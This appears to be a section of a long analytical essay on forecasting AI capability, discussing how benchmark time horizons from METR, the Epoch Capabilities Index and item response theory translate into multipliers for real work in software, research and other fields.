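Naam's post lists three objections from readers. One is that the index behind his benchmark estimates may be a poor measure. He used this index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because METR had not published a horizon for every model he wanted to compare, and its older tasks couldn't measure the best models. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, using a method like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A formula then converts a model's ECI score into a METR-style horizon.

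An error in that translation changes the ratio by the same factor. If the formula gives horizons twice as long as METR would measure, the correct r is about 16 or 20, not 33 or 41. This risk is greatest for the strongest models, because nobody has reliable METR measurements of them to check the formula against.

The conversion looks about right for the companies' own models. The press figure for recent models on METR's tasks is a 50% horizon of 40 hours. A 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long as an 80% horizon, so this corresponds to roughly 7 to 10 hours at 80%, and Naam's estimates for the matched models are a little over six. The 26.7-hour estimate looks less secure, because the same ratio implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, three or four times the press figure. This is another reason to prefer the figures of 33 and 41 to those of 133 and 177.

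### Are some of the tasks impossible?

Another objection is that some of what researchers ask for can't be done by anyone. An idea may not work, or the data needed to find a bug may no longer exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and METR calculates human times only from successful attempts. If an agent's failures on impossible tasks at work are counted, its measured horizon will be shorter even if it is as good as any human.

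The effect can be estimated by adding a term to the curve for the share of impossible tasks, u:

P(success) = (1 − u) / (1 + exp(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here h is the horizon on the tasks that are possible. With the October success rates, this is what happens as u increases:

| Impossible tasks | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 0.50 | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
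| 20% | 0.55 | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost three times longer, and Naam's 33 would fall to about 12. The slope would also be close to the 0.6 typical of METR's suite, so impossible tasks might explain why success at OpenAI seems to depend less on task length. So the objection is serious, but it accounts for only part of the gap. It can't account for much more on short tasks, because if over 20% of them were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. The share of impossible tasks could be higher among long tasks.

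People fail at benchmark tasks too. In METR's original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The best way to settle the question would be to give OpenAI's researchers a sample of the tasks they delegate and count how many they finish. A fair comparison would treat their success rate as the maximum, which could well be below 80%.

### Are Anthropic's models different?

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead of OpenAI and Google that data from those two companies is a poor guide to the best AI. If the strongest model on 1 September was Anthropic's, this weakens the comparison with that model. It doesn't affect the factors of 33 and 41, which use estimates for OpenAI's and Google's own models. For a lead alone to explain the factor of 133, the leading company would have to be seven doublings ahead of OpenAI in real work, which is more than two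 years at four months per doubling.

It is harder to dismiss the narrower objection that Anthropic's models might lose less performance than their rivals when they move from benchmarks to real work. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and what it has released can't be converted into a horizon. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would need to do them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

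Outside evaluators have seen more. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. According to The Rundown AI, the public finding is that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), probably mostly because of AI assistance. This is evidence about the growth of h, but it doesn't show whether r is smaller at Anthropic, because benchmarks already cover clearly defined tasks.

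### Whose hours does OpenAI count?

None of these objections covers the context gap, which could explain more of the ratio than all three. OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the estimated time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates are for an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code, they measure a maintainer's time, whereas METR's measure a newcomer's. The contractors' factor of 5 to 18 would then be part of Naam's 33. Dividing it out would leave a factor of about 2 to 7 for everything else, such as vague instructions, missing feedback and impossible tasks.

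The factor of 5 to 18 is most likely to apply in full at the 80% horizon, where tasks take minutes, and should be somewhat smaller at the 50% horizon, where they take a couple of hours. Along with the gradual slope, this may help explain why r is larger at 80% than at 50%.

Since the 33 probably already includes the context gap, a forecaster shouldn't multiply it by another 5 to 18.

### Work that needs judgement

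People at AI companies can usually tell within hours or days whether their code runs or an experiment has finished. Other work takes longer to judge, or can never be judged definitively. METR began testing this kind of work in its November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.), whose title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

The update includes longer tasks, on which timing people is expensive, and tasks that a program can't score. In one of the latter, described by Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

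Such results are hard to turn into a multiplier because a success rate of zero only puts an upper limit on the horizon, and that limit depends on the number of attempts. After 20 failed attempts, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon would then be at most an eighth of the time a person needs to design a useful test. Human success rates matter too, because experienced researchers also design tests that their colleagues don't want.

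Length probably doesn't explain why models failed the philosophy task, since a person can read and score an argument fairly quickly. If success depends mainly on judgement and hardly at all on length, the slope is close to zero and there may be no meaningful horizon to divide. The forecaster would do better to track the score itself and estimate when it will reach the human level.

People at OpenAI interviewed for the November report had similar complaints about their agents, criticising their research judgement and the amount of "AI slop" they produced, according to The Rundown AI. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Weak judgement was a real obstacle in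 autumn 2026, but it may not last as long as a judged multiplier of several hundred would imply.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. It is still unclear how much of the progress on checkable tasks carries over to work like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

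### Choosing a value for r

For programming and research at an AI company, the evidence supports an r of roughly 10 to 20 at 50% reliability and 10 to 40 at 80%. The lower values apply if many delegated tasks are impossible. With a software horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of four months, a 160-hour milestone is 8 months away on benchmark tasks and 25 months away on real work if r is 18.

The gap between benchmark tasks and real work could be larger or smaller in other workplaces. Staff at AI companies know better than most people what to ask of a model, and their code and tools are set up for agents, so the gap might be larger at a bank or a hospital. But AI research involves more new problems than routine programming does, so the gap might be smaller at a company that mainly updates websites.

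The two multipliers can also overlap. In computer use, m is about 50, and multiplying it by an r of 18 gives 900, which would leave current agents with a 50% horizon of under three minutes for real jobs on a computer. That seems too pessimistic. OSWorld 2.0 already includes some of the obstacles that make real software work harder than METR's tasks, such as having to ask the user for missing information. When the benchmark in the target field is more realistic than the one in software, m already includes part of r. The forecaster should then lower r, or measure the whole gap directly by testing a model on a few dozen real tasks from the target field and timing the people who normally do them.

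## Can one number describe the gap between two fields?

The formulas so far treat m as a constant. If m is 10, the target field's horizon is one tenth as long as software's at every reliability level, on every date and at every task length. In real fields, m can vary with each of these, and in some it varies so much that a single number isn't useful.

### How slopes change the multiplier

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success probability p, which shows how much m changes with the reliability level when two fields have different slopes. With the slope β measured per doubling of task length, it becomes:

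horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(ln 2 / β)

At 80% reliability the bracket is 1/4. A slope of 0.6 then makes the 80% horizon 5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a slope of 0.3 makes it 25 times shorter. Dividing one field's horizon by the other's gives the multiplier at any reliability level:

m at p = m at 50% × (1/p − 1)^(ln 2 × (1/β software − 1/β target))

The table applies this to a software horizon of 40 hours with a slope of 0.6 and a contract horizon of four hours with a slope of 0.3. The lags are based on an assumed doubling time of four months.

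| Reliability | Software horizon | Contract horizon | m | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 hours | 98 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 50% | 40 hours | 4 hours | 10 | 13 months |
| 80% | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 50 | 23 months |
| 90% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 minutes | 127 | 28 months |

The two curves cross at 400 hours, where the model has a 12% chance of succeeding in either field. On longer tasks it would do better at contracts, although a multiplier of 10 suggests that contracts are always harder.

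Slopes differ between benchmarks. METR found a steeper slope on LiveCodeBench than in its own suite. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, length stopped predicting success once models got most of the questions right, so a slope can also change as models improve.

Multipliers at 80% are more uncertain because evaluators rarely measure 80% horizons separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom independently. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore have a shorter estimated 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If that is right, comparing METR's 80% figure with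 a target horizon that allows for this variation would make m about ten times too large. Using the same method in both fields should remove much of the error.

A low slope can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that results from many different tasks can't show how much of the curve comes from differences between the tasks and how much comes from longer work giving a model more chances to make a fatal mistake.

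Suppose half of a field's tasks are as hard for AI as software tasks of the same length (m = 1), and the other half are as hard as software tasks 100 times longer (m = 100). Both halves have a slope of 0.6. If the software horizon is 40 hours, the horizon is 40 hours for the first half and 24 minutes for the second. The horizon for the whole field is four hours, so m = 10. But the slope for the whole field is only about 0.25 at that point, and m at 80% success is 34.

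METR's software tasks also vary in difficulty, even at the same length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if length alone determined the chance of success, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but this actually happened 83% of the time.

### When length barely predicts success

The flattest slopes come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT study of text-based work whose week-long horizon implied a multiplier well below 1. The study started from the O\*NET list of work tasks and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do it. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered these in up to 700 words.

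American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The workers also estimated how long each example would take a person. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Sixty per cent of answers scored at least 7.

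Success hardly depended on task length. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, or 0.08 per doubling, which is a third of METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon. At that slope, making a task ten times longer lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the rate would fall to 17%.

Mertens and colleagues tested some possible explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Their study had no tasks lasting a few seconds, but METR's curve stayed steep when they removed such tasks from its data. Workers' time estimates were surely imprecise, which flattens a slope, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks have more definite answers.

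The format of the test probably also matters. In computing and mathematical occupations, the slope was 0.29 per tenfold increase, barely steeper than average, so moving away from software can't be the whole explanation. Reducing a 20-hour job to a 150-word description and a 700-word answer may remove much of what makes long work hard, such as keeping track of files or dealing with other people.

Such a flat curve makes the multiplier almost meaningless. For leading models in summer 2025, the study's estimates imply a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours and an 80% horizon of two and a half minutes. Compared with GPT-5's software horizons, this gives a multiplier of 0.002 at 50% and of 9 to 14 at 80%, so text-based work looks either hundreds of times easier than software or about ten times harder. (The 1,300 hours is also far outside the data, since 99% of the examples took five days or less.)

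The trouble is that a multiplier turns a difference in success rates into a difference in length, and to do so it divides by the slope. When the slopes are equal:

m = 2^(gap in log-odds / β)

In the study, 55.6% of computing answers and 49.8% of legal answers were good enough to use, a gap of 0.23 in log-odds. The multiplier m for legal work would be 1.3 with a slope of 0.6, but more than 6 with the slope measured for computing. The slope measured for legal work was indistinguishable from zero, and m can't be calculated from a slope of zero.

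Doubling times are misleading here for the same reason. The horizon for text-based work doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate for software, yet the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year. In software, a slope of 0.6 per doubling and a doubling time of four months imply a rise of 1.8 a year, more than four times as fast.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate, which a forecaster can do without a horizon or a multiplier. Leading models succeeded at about 70% of 1.5-hour tasks in summer 2025. If the log-odds of success keep rising by 0.41 a year, the success rate on these tasks will reach 90% in late 2028. Mertens and colleagues regard such extrapolations as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to slow.

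### Fields that grow at different rates

A multiplier also changes over time if the two horizons double at different rates. It doubles every

(D software × D target) / (D target − D software)

months, or halves if the result is negative. If software doubles every 4 months and the target field every 20, as self-driving did, m doubles every 5 months. A multiplier of 10 becomes 53 after a year and 279 after two, so it needs a date as well as a reliability level.

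Treating the multiplier as a constant can make a forecast badly wrong. With a software horizon of 40 hours and m = 10, the target field's horizon is four hours now. If it doubled as fast as the software horizon, it would reach 160 hours in 21 months. If it doubled every 20 months, it would take almost nine years. Here the multiplier only estimates the starting point, and the forecaster needs the target field's own doubling time to project growth from there.

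Small differences in growth rate do little harm because they change the multiplier slowly. At AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for cybersecurity and 4.2 months for software, the multiplier would take more than three years to double. Measurement error can also easily make equal growth rates look different. If two fields grew at the same rate but were measured at opposite ends of METR's 95% interval for the software doubling time (107 to 161 days), the multiplier between them would appear to double every ten and a half months.

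The monthly gain in log-odds of success equals the slope β divided by the horizon's doubling time D. For software with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, the gain is 0.15. If better models raise the log-odds equally in a field with a slope of 0.3, that field's horizon doubles every two months, and a multiplier m of 10 would halve every four months. For m to stay constant, log-odds in the flatter field would have to rise only half as fast as in software.

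Assuming a constant lag and assuming a constant multiplier lead to different forecasts when software's growth rate changes. Suppose a field follows software's path exactly, 23 months behind. While software's horizon doubles every seven months, the multiplier m is about 10. If the doubling time falls to four months, m rises to about 54 over the next two years. If the field instead sped up at the same time as software, its multiplier would stay the same and its lag would shrink. METR warned in 2025 that it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. That question matters more for a long forecast than the exact size of today's gap.

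### Equal ratios are not equal steps in difficulty

Even with equal slopes and growth rates, a constant multiplier works only if human time measures difficulty in the same way at every task length. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian estimated a difficulty for each of METR's 228 tasks, then fitted a spline, a flexible curve that in this case could not fall, to show how difficulty changes with human time. The curve was flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time doesn't measure difficulty in the same way at every length, even within software.

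The relationship was close to a straight line outside the flat stretch. Allowing for the bend improved predictions on all 12 measures, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, but made almost no difference for the strongest models.

A multiplier of ten can describe either a small gap in difficulty or a large one if difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Suppose every contract task is as hard as a software task ten times longer. A three-minute contract task then matches a 30-minute software task, which is hardly more difficult than a three-minute software task. But a 30-minute contract task matches a five-hour software task, which is much more difficult than a 30-minute one. Models would do about equally well in the two fields on short tasks, but much worse on contracts than on software when the tasks are longer.

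Alternatively, contract work might add the same amount of difficulty at every task length. The multiplier would then be larger for short tasks than for long ones, because difficulty rises more slowly with length among short tasks, and it takes a larger change in length to match the added difficulty. If each doubling of length added the same difficulty, this would be equivalent to using one multiplier for all lengths. METR's tasks can't show which description is closer to the truth for contracts, because they cover only software and related work.

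For current forecasts, the bigger worry is with long tasks. The longest of the 228 tasks take about 30 hours. A forecast with m = 20 and a 160-hour milestone depends on the difficulty of software tasks that take 3,200 hours, more than 100 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for new, longer tasks to stay on the straight line, and suggest that difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply. If it levelled off between 300 and 3,000 hours, raising m from 2 to 20 for that milestone would barely change the forecast date. If it rose twice as fast as it does now, the same change would delay the date by 27 months instead of 13.

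The bend also raises doubts about what METR's chart measures. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on any particular task length. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. The chart may therefore measure ability more accurately than it measures the hours shown on its axis.

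### Is a field the right unit?

Forecasters choose a multiplier for a whole field, such as law or biology, because jobs and companies are organised by field. But differences within a field can be larger than differences between fields, and software is the best example.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2026 that AI was far ahead of its usual level on software tasks that need no new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. He had expected 50% time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times longer than on METR's suite, but he now estimated that they were about 20 times longer and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. Factors of 20 or more correspond to difficulty multipliers of 0.05 or less relative to METR's tasks.

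Easy checking helps both when companies train a model and when the model tests its own work on a new task, according to Greenblatt. He expects a large gap between tasks the AI can check for itself and tasks that only its developers can check during training. He thinks the further gap to tasks that nobody can easily check is much smaller. If he is right, a field where examiners can mark the answers but an agent can't test its own work may be closer to hard-to-check work than to easy-to-check software tasks.

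He based part of his estimate on his own trials. With some guidance and occasional reminders, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, though the code was poor. When he asked them to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised, their progress amounted to between a few days and a little over a week of work. They were bad at finding promising ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

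Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, developed with METR, tests whether models can rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, which is 7 to 57 times the 12-hour horizon of the previous version, Opus 4.6, on METR's tasks.

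One success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, and models have probably seen some of the original programs during training. However, Epoch AI found that models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had apparently memorised. A toolkit with more than 40 commands also may not be one long task in METR's sense, because several programmers could divide it up.

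The advantage may also apply only at moderate reliability. Greenblatt forecast a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but expected more like hours or days at 90%. Those figures imply a slope of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. With a slope of 0.25, a multiplier of 0.05 at 50% becomes 1.7 at 90%, and the advantage over METR's tasks disappears. The Redwood Research post notes that "reliability" is an awkward word here, because most failures come from some tasks being harder for AI than others, not from random mistakes.

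At the high end for software, delegated work at OpenAI had an r of about 18. Within programming and AI research, r therefore varies by a factor of about 360, from 0.05 to 18, whereas most of the measured multipliers between fields were below 5. Checkable work in law or finance might resemble checkable software work more than it resembles other work in the same profession.

A single multiplier can hide large differences within a field. In the earlier example of a mixed field, half the tasks had m = 1 and half had m = 100, which gave m = 10 for the field. With a software horizon of 40 hours and a four-month doubling time, models are forecast to reach 50% success on the field's 160-hour tasks in 21 months. That 50% would be an average of 88% on the easier half and 12% on the harder half. The easier half would have reached 50% after 8 months, and the harder half would need 35. An employer would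 learn far more from separate multipliers for the two types than from the combined date.

Deciding on the types is hard because *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* found that the usual features explained very little within METR's suite.

A task's type can also look different as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce an experiment from a paper on AI safety. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so bad that a check would have had little to grade, and in 2023 the task would have seemed unsuitable for training by automatic rewards. If a forecaster had called the task "uncheckable" and given it a large multiplier, that choice would have reflected the weakness of the models at the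 time as much as the task itself. Types based on fixed facts, such as whether there is a correct answer to compare with, should stay valid longer than types based on what models can easily check today.

### When a constant multiplier is good enough

None of this rules out using one number over a limited range. Most judged multipliers are uncertain by more than a factor of two, and at a four-month doubling time an error of two moves the forecast date by only four months. A constant m stays within that margin if the fields are similar enough in these respects:

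- **Slope.** With a software slope of 0.6, the target field's slope should be between about 0.42 and 1.06. The multiplier then changes by less than a factor of two between 50% and 80% reliability.
- **Growth.** For a two-year forecast with software doubling every four months, the target horizon should double every 3.4 to 4.8 months. Longer forecasts need a closer match.
- **Length.** The target task's length, multiplied by m, should fall where software difficulty is known to rise steadily, from about half an hour to 30 hours.
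- **Mix of tasks.** The tasks in the milestone should be of the same types as those used to estimate m. A multiplier from short, checkable tasks may not apply to a long project that needs new ideas.

Computer use nearly meets these conditions. Its slope and growth rate are close to software's, and its estimated multiplier changed by less than a factor of two between early 2025 and June 2026. The 20-minute horizon in June 2026 corresponds to about 16 hours of software work, which is still within the measured range.

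A forecast for month-long computer projects would not meet the condition on length. The value m = 50 is well supported for jobs of a few minutes to a couple of hours, but applying it to a 160-hour project is an extrapolation. The project would correspond to 8,000 hours of software work, and nobody has measured how difficult such tasks are for AI.

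## Can statistics replace the judged numbers?

Statistics can replace some of the judgement, but only where models have already attempted scored tasks. Test designers use *item response theory* (IRT) to compare students who sat different exams. It uses records of which questions each student answered correctly to estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty on one scale. With AI models as the students, the same method can put software tasks and tasks from another field, such as contract work, on one scale, so forecasters can estimate the difference in difficulty instead of guessing it.

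The usual version gives each model an ability θ, and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

The IRT curve has the same shape as METR's horizon curve, with θ in place of log2 h, b in place of log2 t, and a in place of the slope. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while IRT estimates it from which models succeed.

### Three models and two benchmarks

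Suppose one benchmark consists of software tasks and another of contract tasks, and every task takes a person an hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, a is 1 throughout. Models A and B have attempted both benchmarks, and model C has attempted only the contract tasks.

| Model | Software | Log-odds | Contracts | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 12% | −2 |
| B | 73% | 1 | 27% | −1 |
| C | not tested | | 50% | 0 |

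A and B both score 2 lower in log-odds on contracts than on software, so the contract tasks are 2 units harder. C has no software results, but the method can still place it on the software scale. Its even chance on contracts puts it 2 units above the software tasks, so it should succeed on about 88% of them.

If the difficulty of software tasks rises by 0.6 units with each doubling of task length, a 2-unit difference in difficulty equals about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of about 10. The one-hour contract tasks are therefore about as hard as ten-hour software tasks, so the multiplier m is about 10.

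Real results are less consistent than this. If the gap had been 1 for A and 3 for B, the method would still give a difference of about 2, even though the multiplier would be 3 for A and 32 for B.

The success rates show only that a contract task is as hard as ten hours of software work, not how long it takes a lawyer. If it took a lawyer five hours instead of one, m would be 2 instead of 10. So a forecaster still needs human times in the target field, even if only for a few tasks.

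### From difficulty to hours

*BRIDGE* applies this method to five benchmarks together. The researchers had results for about half of the possible pairs of model and task, which was enough to estimate each task's difficulty. They then compared difficulty with human time on METR's original 170 tasks. A straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They could then use the line to predict human time for any other task from its difficulty.

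They checked the predictions on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used. SWE-bench Verified sorts its 500 tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the typical prediction rose from band to band. On Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, 92.3% of predictions were between half and double the time of the fastest human team. But the predictions explained less than half of the variation between problems (R² = 0.45). Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, asked to estimate the Cybench times from descriptions of the problems, got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated the times.

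The Cybench comparison leaves out every problem that no model solved. When all models fail a task, the results don't show whether it was slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Leaving such problems out makes hacking look closer to software than it is. This may partly explain why the predictions fit with a multiplier of about 1, while the July 2025 study of hacking, which also relied on the fastest teams, implied 18.

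*BRIDGE* also predicts times for GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations written by professionals to reflect their real work. The most common predictions were about 4 to 15 minutes. That is probably not how long the tasks take people. It is better to read the prediction as a software-equivalent length: the tasks are as hard for models as 4 to 15 minutes of software work. If a task with a prediction of ten minutes actually takes a professional four hours, m is about 0.04. (An AI judge marked these answers without seeing an expert's answer, so lenient marking could also make the tasks look easy.)

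Because all the predicted times are in software hours, a model's 50% horizon should be the same in every field. The method can't reveal a gap between fields until someone compares its predictions with real human times. So the multiplier of 2.5 calculated earlier from *BRIDGE*'s two-hour horizon and METR's five hours is little evidence of how hard the other fields are. More likely, the two methods give different horizons for the same models.

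One possible reason is that the data linked the newest models to METR's tasks only indirectly. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro had GDPval results but no METR results, so they were connected to METR's tasks only through benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which older models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also attempted.

### Joining benchmarks by their total scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapts the method to benchmarks that publish only an overall score for each model. A model with capability C should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

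score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. Few models have been tested on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, but many have been tested on neighbouring ones, and these overlaps link all 38 benchmarks on one scale. The scale has no natural units, so the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

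To turn capability into time, they took about 60% of the models that METR had measured, chosen at random, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their horizons:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

On the remaining 40%, capability predicted the log horizon with an R² of 0.85. The science test GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62.

The formula is given without units, but checking it against METR's measurements of GPT-5 and other models shows that the result is in minutes. For GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, the formula gives exp(3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58), or about 181, and METR measured 137 minutes.

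| Model | Capability | Converted horizon | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The errors are at most a factor of 1.4, which is less than two months of progress. But some of these models were probably used to fit the line, so this checks the units and is not an independent test.

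The paper's own forecast also uses a confusing unit. It extends the trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which the formula converts to about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. The paper reports this as 17 weeks, apparently counting all 168 hours in each week. A reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would get 680 hours, an error equivalent to about six months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

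### Predicting horizons from an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used, is the maintained version of this scale. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The scale is now set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The formula above implies a similar figure, about 4.5 points per doubling.

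Forecasters use the index because METR's measurements are slow and have a ceiling. Even when the human times exist, METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to measure a model. An index score needs only published results, and it keeps rising after the longest tasks in METR's suite become too easy.

The predictions have been useful but rough. An article by Mordi reports three that Epoch AI made in December 2025. METR's later suite gave these results:

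| Model | Predicted from the index | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

All three predictions are within a factor of two, but the model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one. The index had an R² of 0.92 with METR's results at the time, mostly because both had risen enormously over the years. That didn't mean the index could rank three models released within a month of each other.

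Anthropic calculates a version of the index that includes its own internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's analysis from spring 2026, read the scores off Anthropic's published chart and fitted them to METR's horizons. For Claude Mythos Preview, it predicted 40.3 hours at 50% reliability and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR then measured 3.1 hours at 80% for an early version of the model. The 50% horizon was too long for METR's suite to measure reliably.

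The one prediction that METR could check was 1.8 times too long. In a follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant pointed out that the index score belonged to the finished model, which AISI had found did much better than the early version on some cyber tests. This defence is fair, but it leaves the prediction untested. By then Anthropic had recalculated its index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, and that change alone cut the predicted 50% horizon to 33.8 hours.

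The 40-hour prediction also extends a straight line to more than three times the longest horizon METR had measured, which was about 12 hours. The line fit the data below 12 hours almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), but that can't show whether it stays straight above 12 hours, a doubt Nguyen and Fithian also raised about longer tasks. A forecaster who uses the index beyond the tested range is still making a judgement.

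A forecaster needs neither hours nor a multiplier if the milestone is a benchmark score. According to Epoch AI, the best index score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.25 points a month. At that rate, if the best model is at 166 and a law benchmark has a difficulty of 175, models should reach 50% on it in about seven months.

Getting from 50% to a dependable score can take much longer on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty: ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, which has a slope of 0.08. Going from 50% to 80% on ARC-AGI takes a capability gain of about 7 points, or five months at the recent pace. On WeirdML it takes about 17 points, or 14 months.

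### What one scale hides

A single capability score treats a model as equally strong everywhere. In the Rosetta Stone data, Claude models did better than their capability scores implied on coding and worse on a test of recognising places from images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The index's December predictions for METR's mostly software tasks were wrong in the same direction, putting Gemini 3 Pro's horizon too high and Claude Opus 4.5's too low.

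Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra scores of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. With GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes as the baseline and one doubling per 5 points, those scores convert to horizons of 21, 37 and 16 hours. Press reports put recent models at about 40 hours. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall (164) but higher in software (167).

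Subtracting the software score from the mathematics score doesn't give a valid multiplier, because each index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. GPT-5 therefore has the same score in mathematics and software, however large the real gap between the two fields is. The indices can show that Astra is unusually good at mathematics for a model of its general level, but not that mathematics is easier for AI than software, or that AI is improving faster at it.

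The index also gives little information about work that no benchmark covers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

### Three options for a field with no data

These methods require models' scores on tasks in the target field. Without those scores, the forecaster can ask experts, run a small timed test, or use the multiplier from the most similar field that has been measured.

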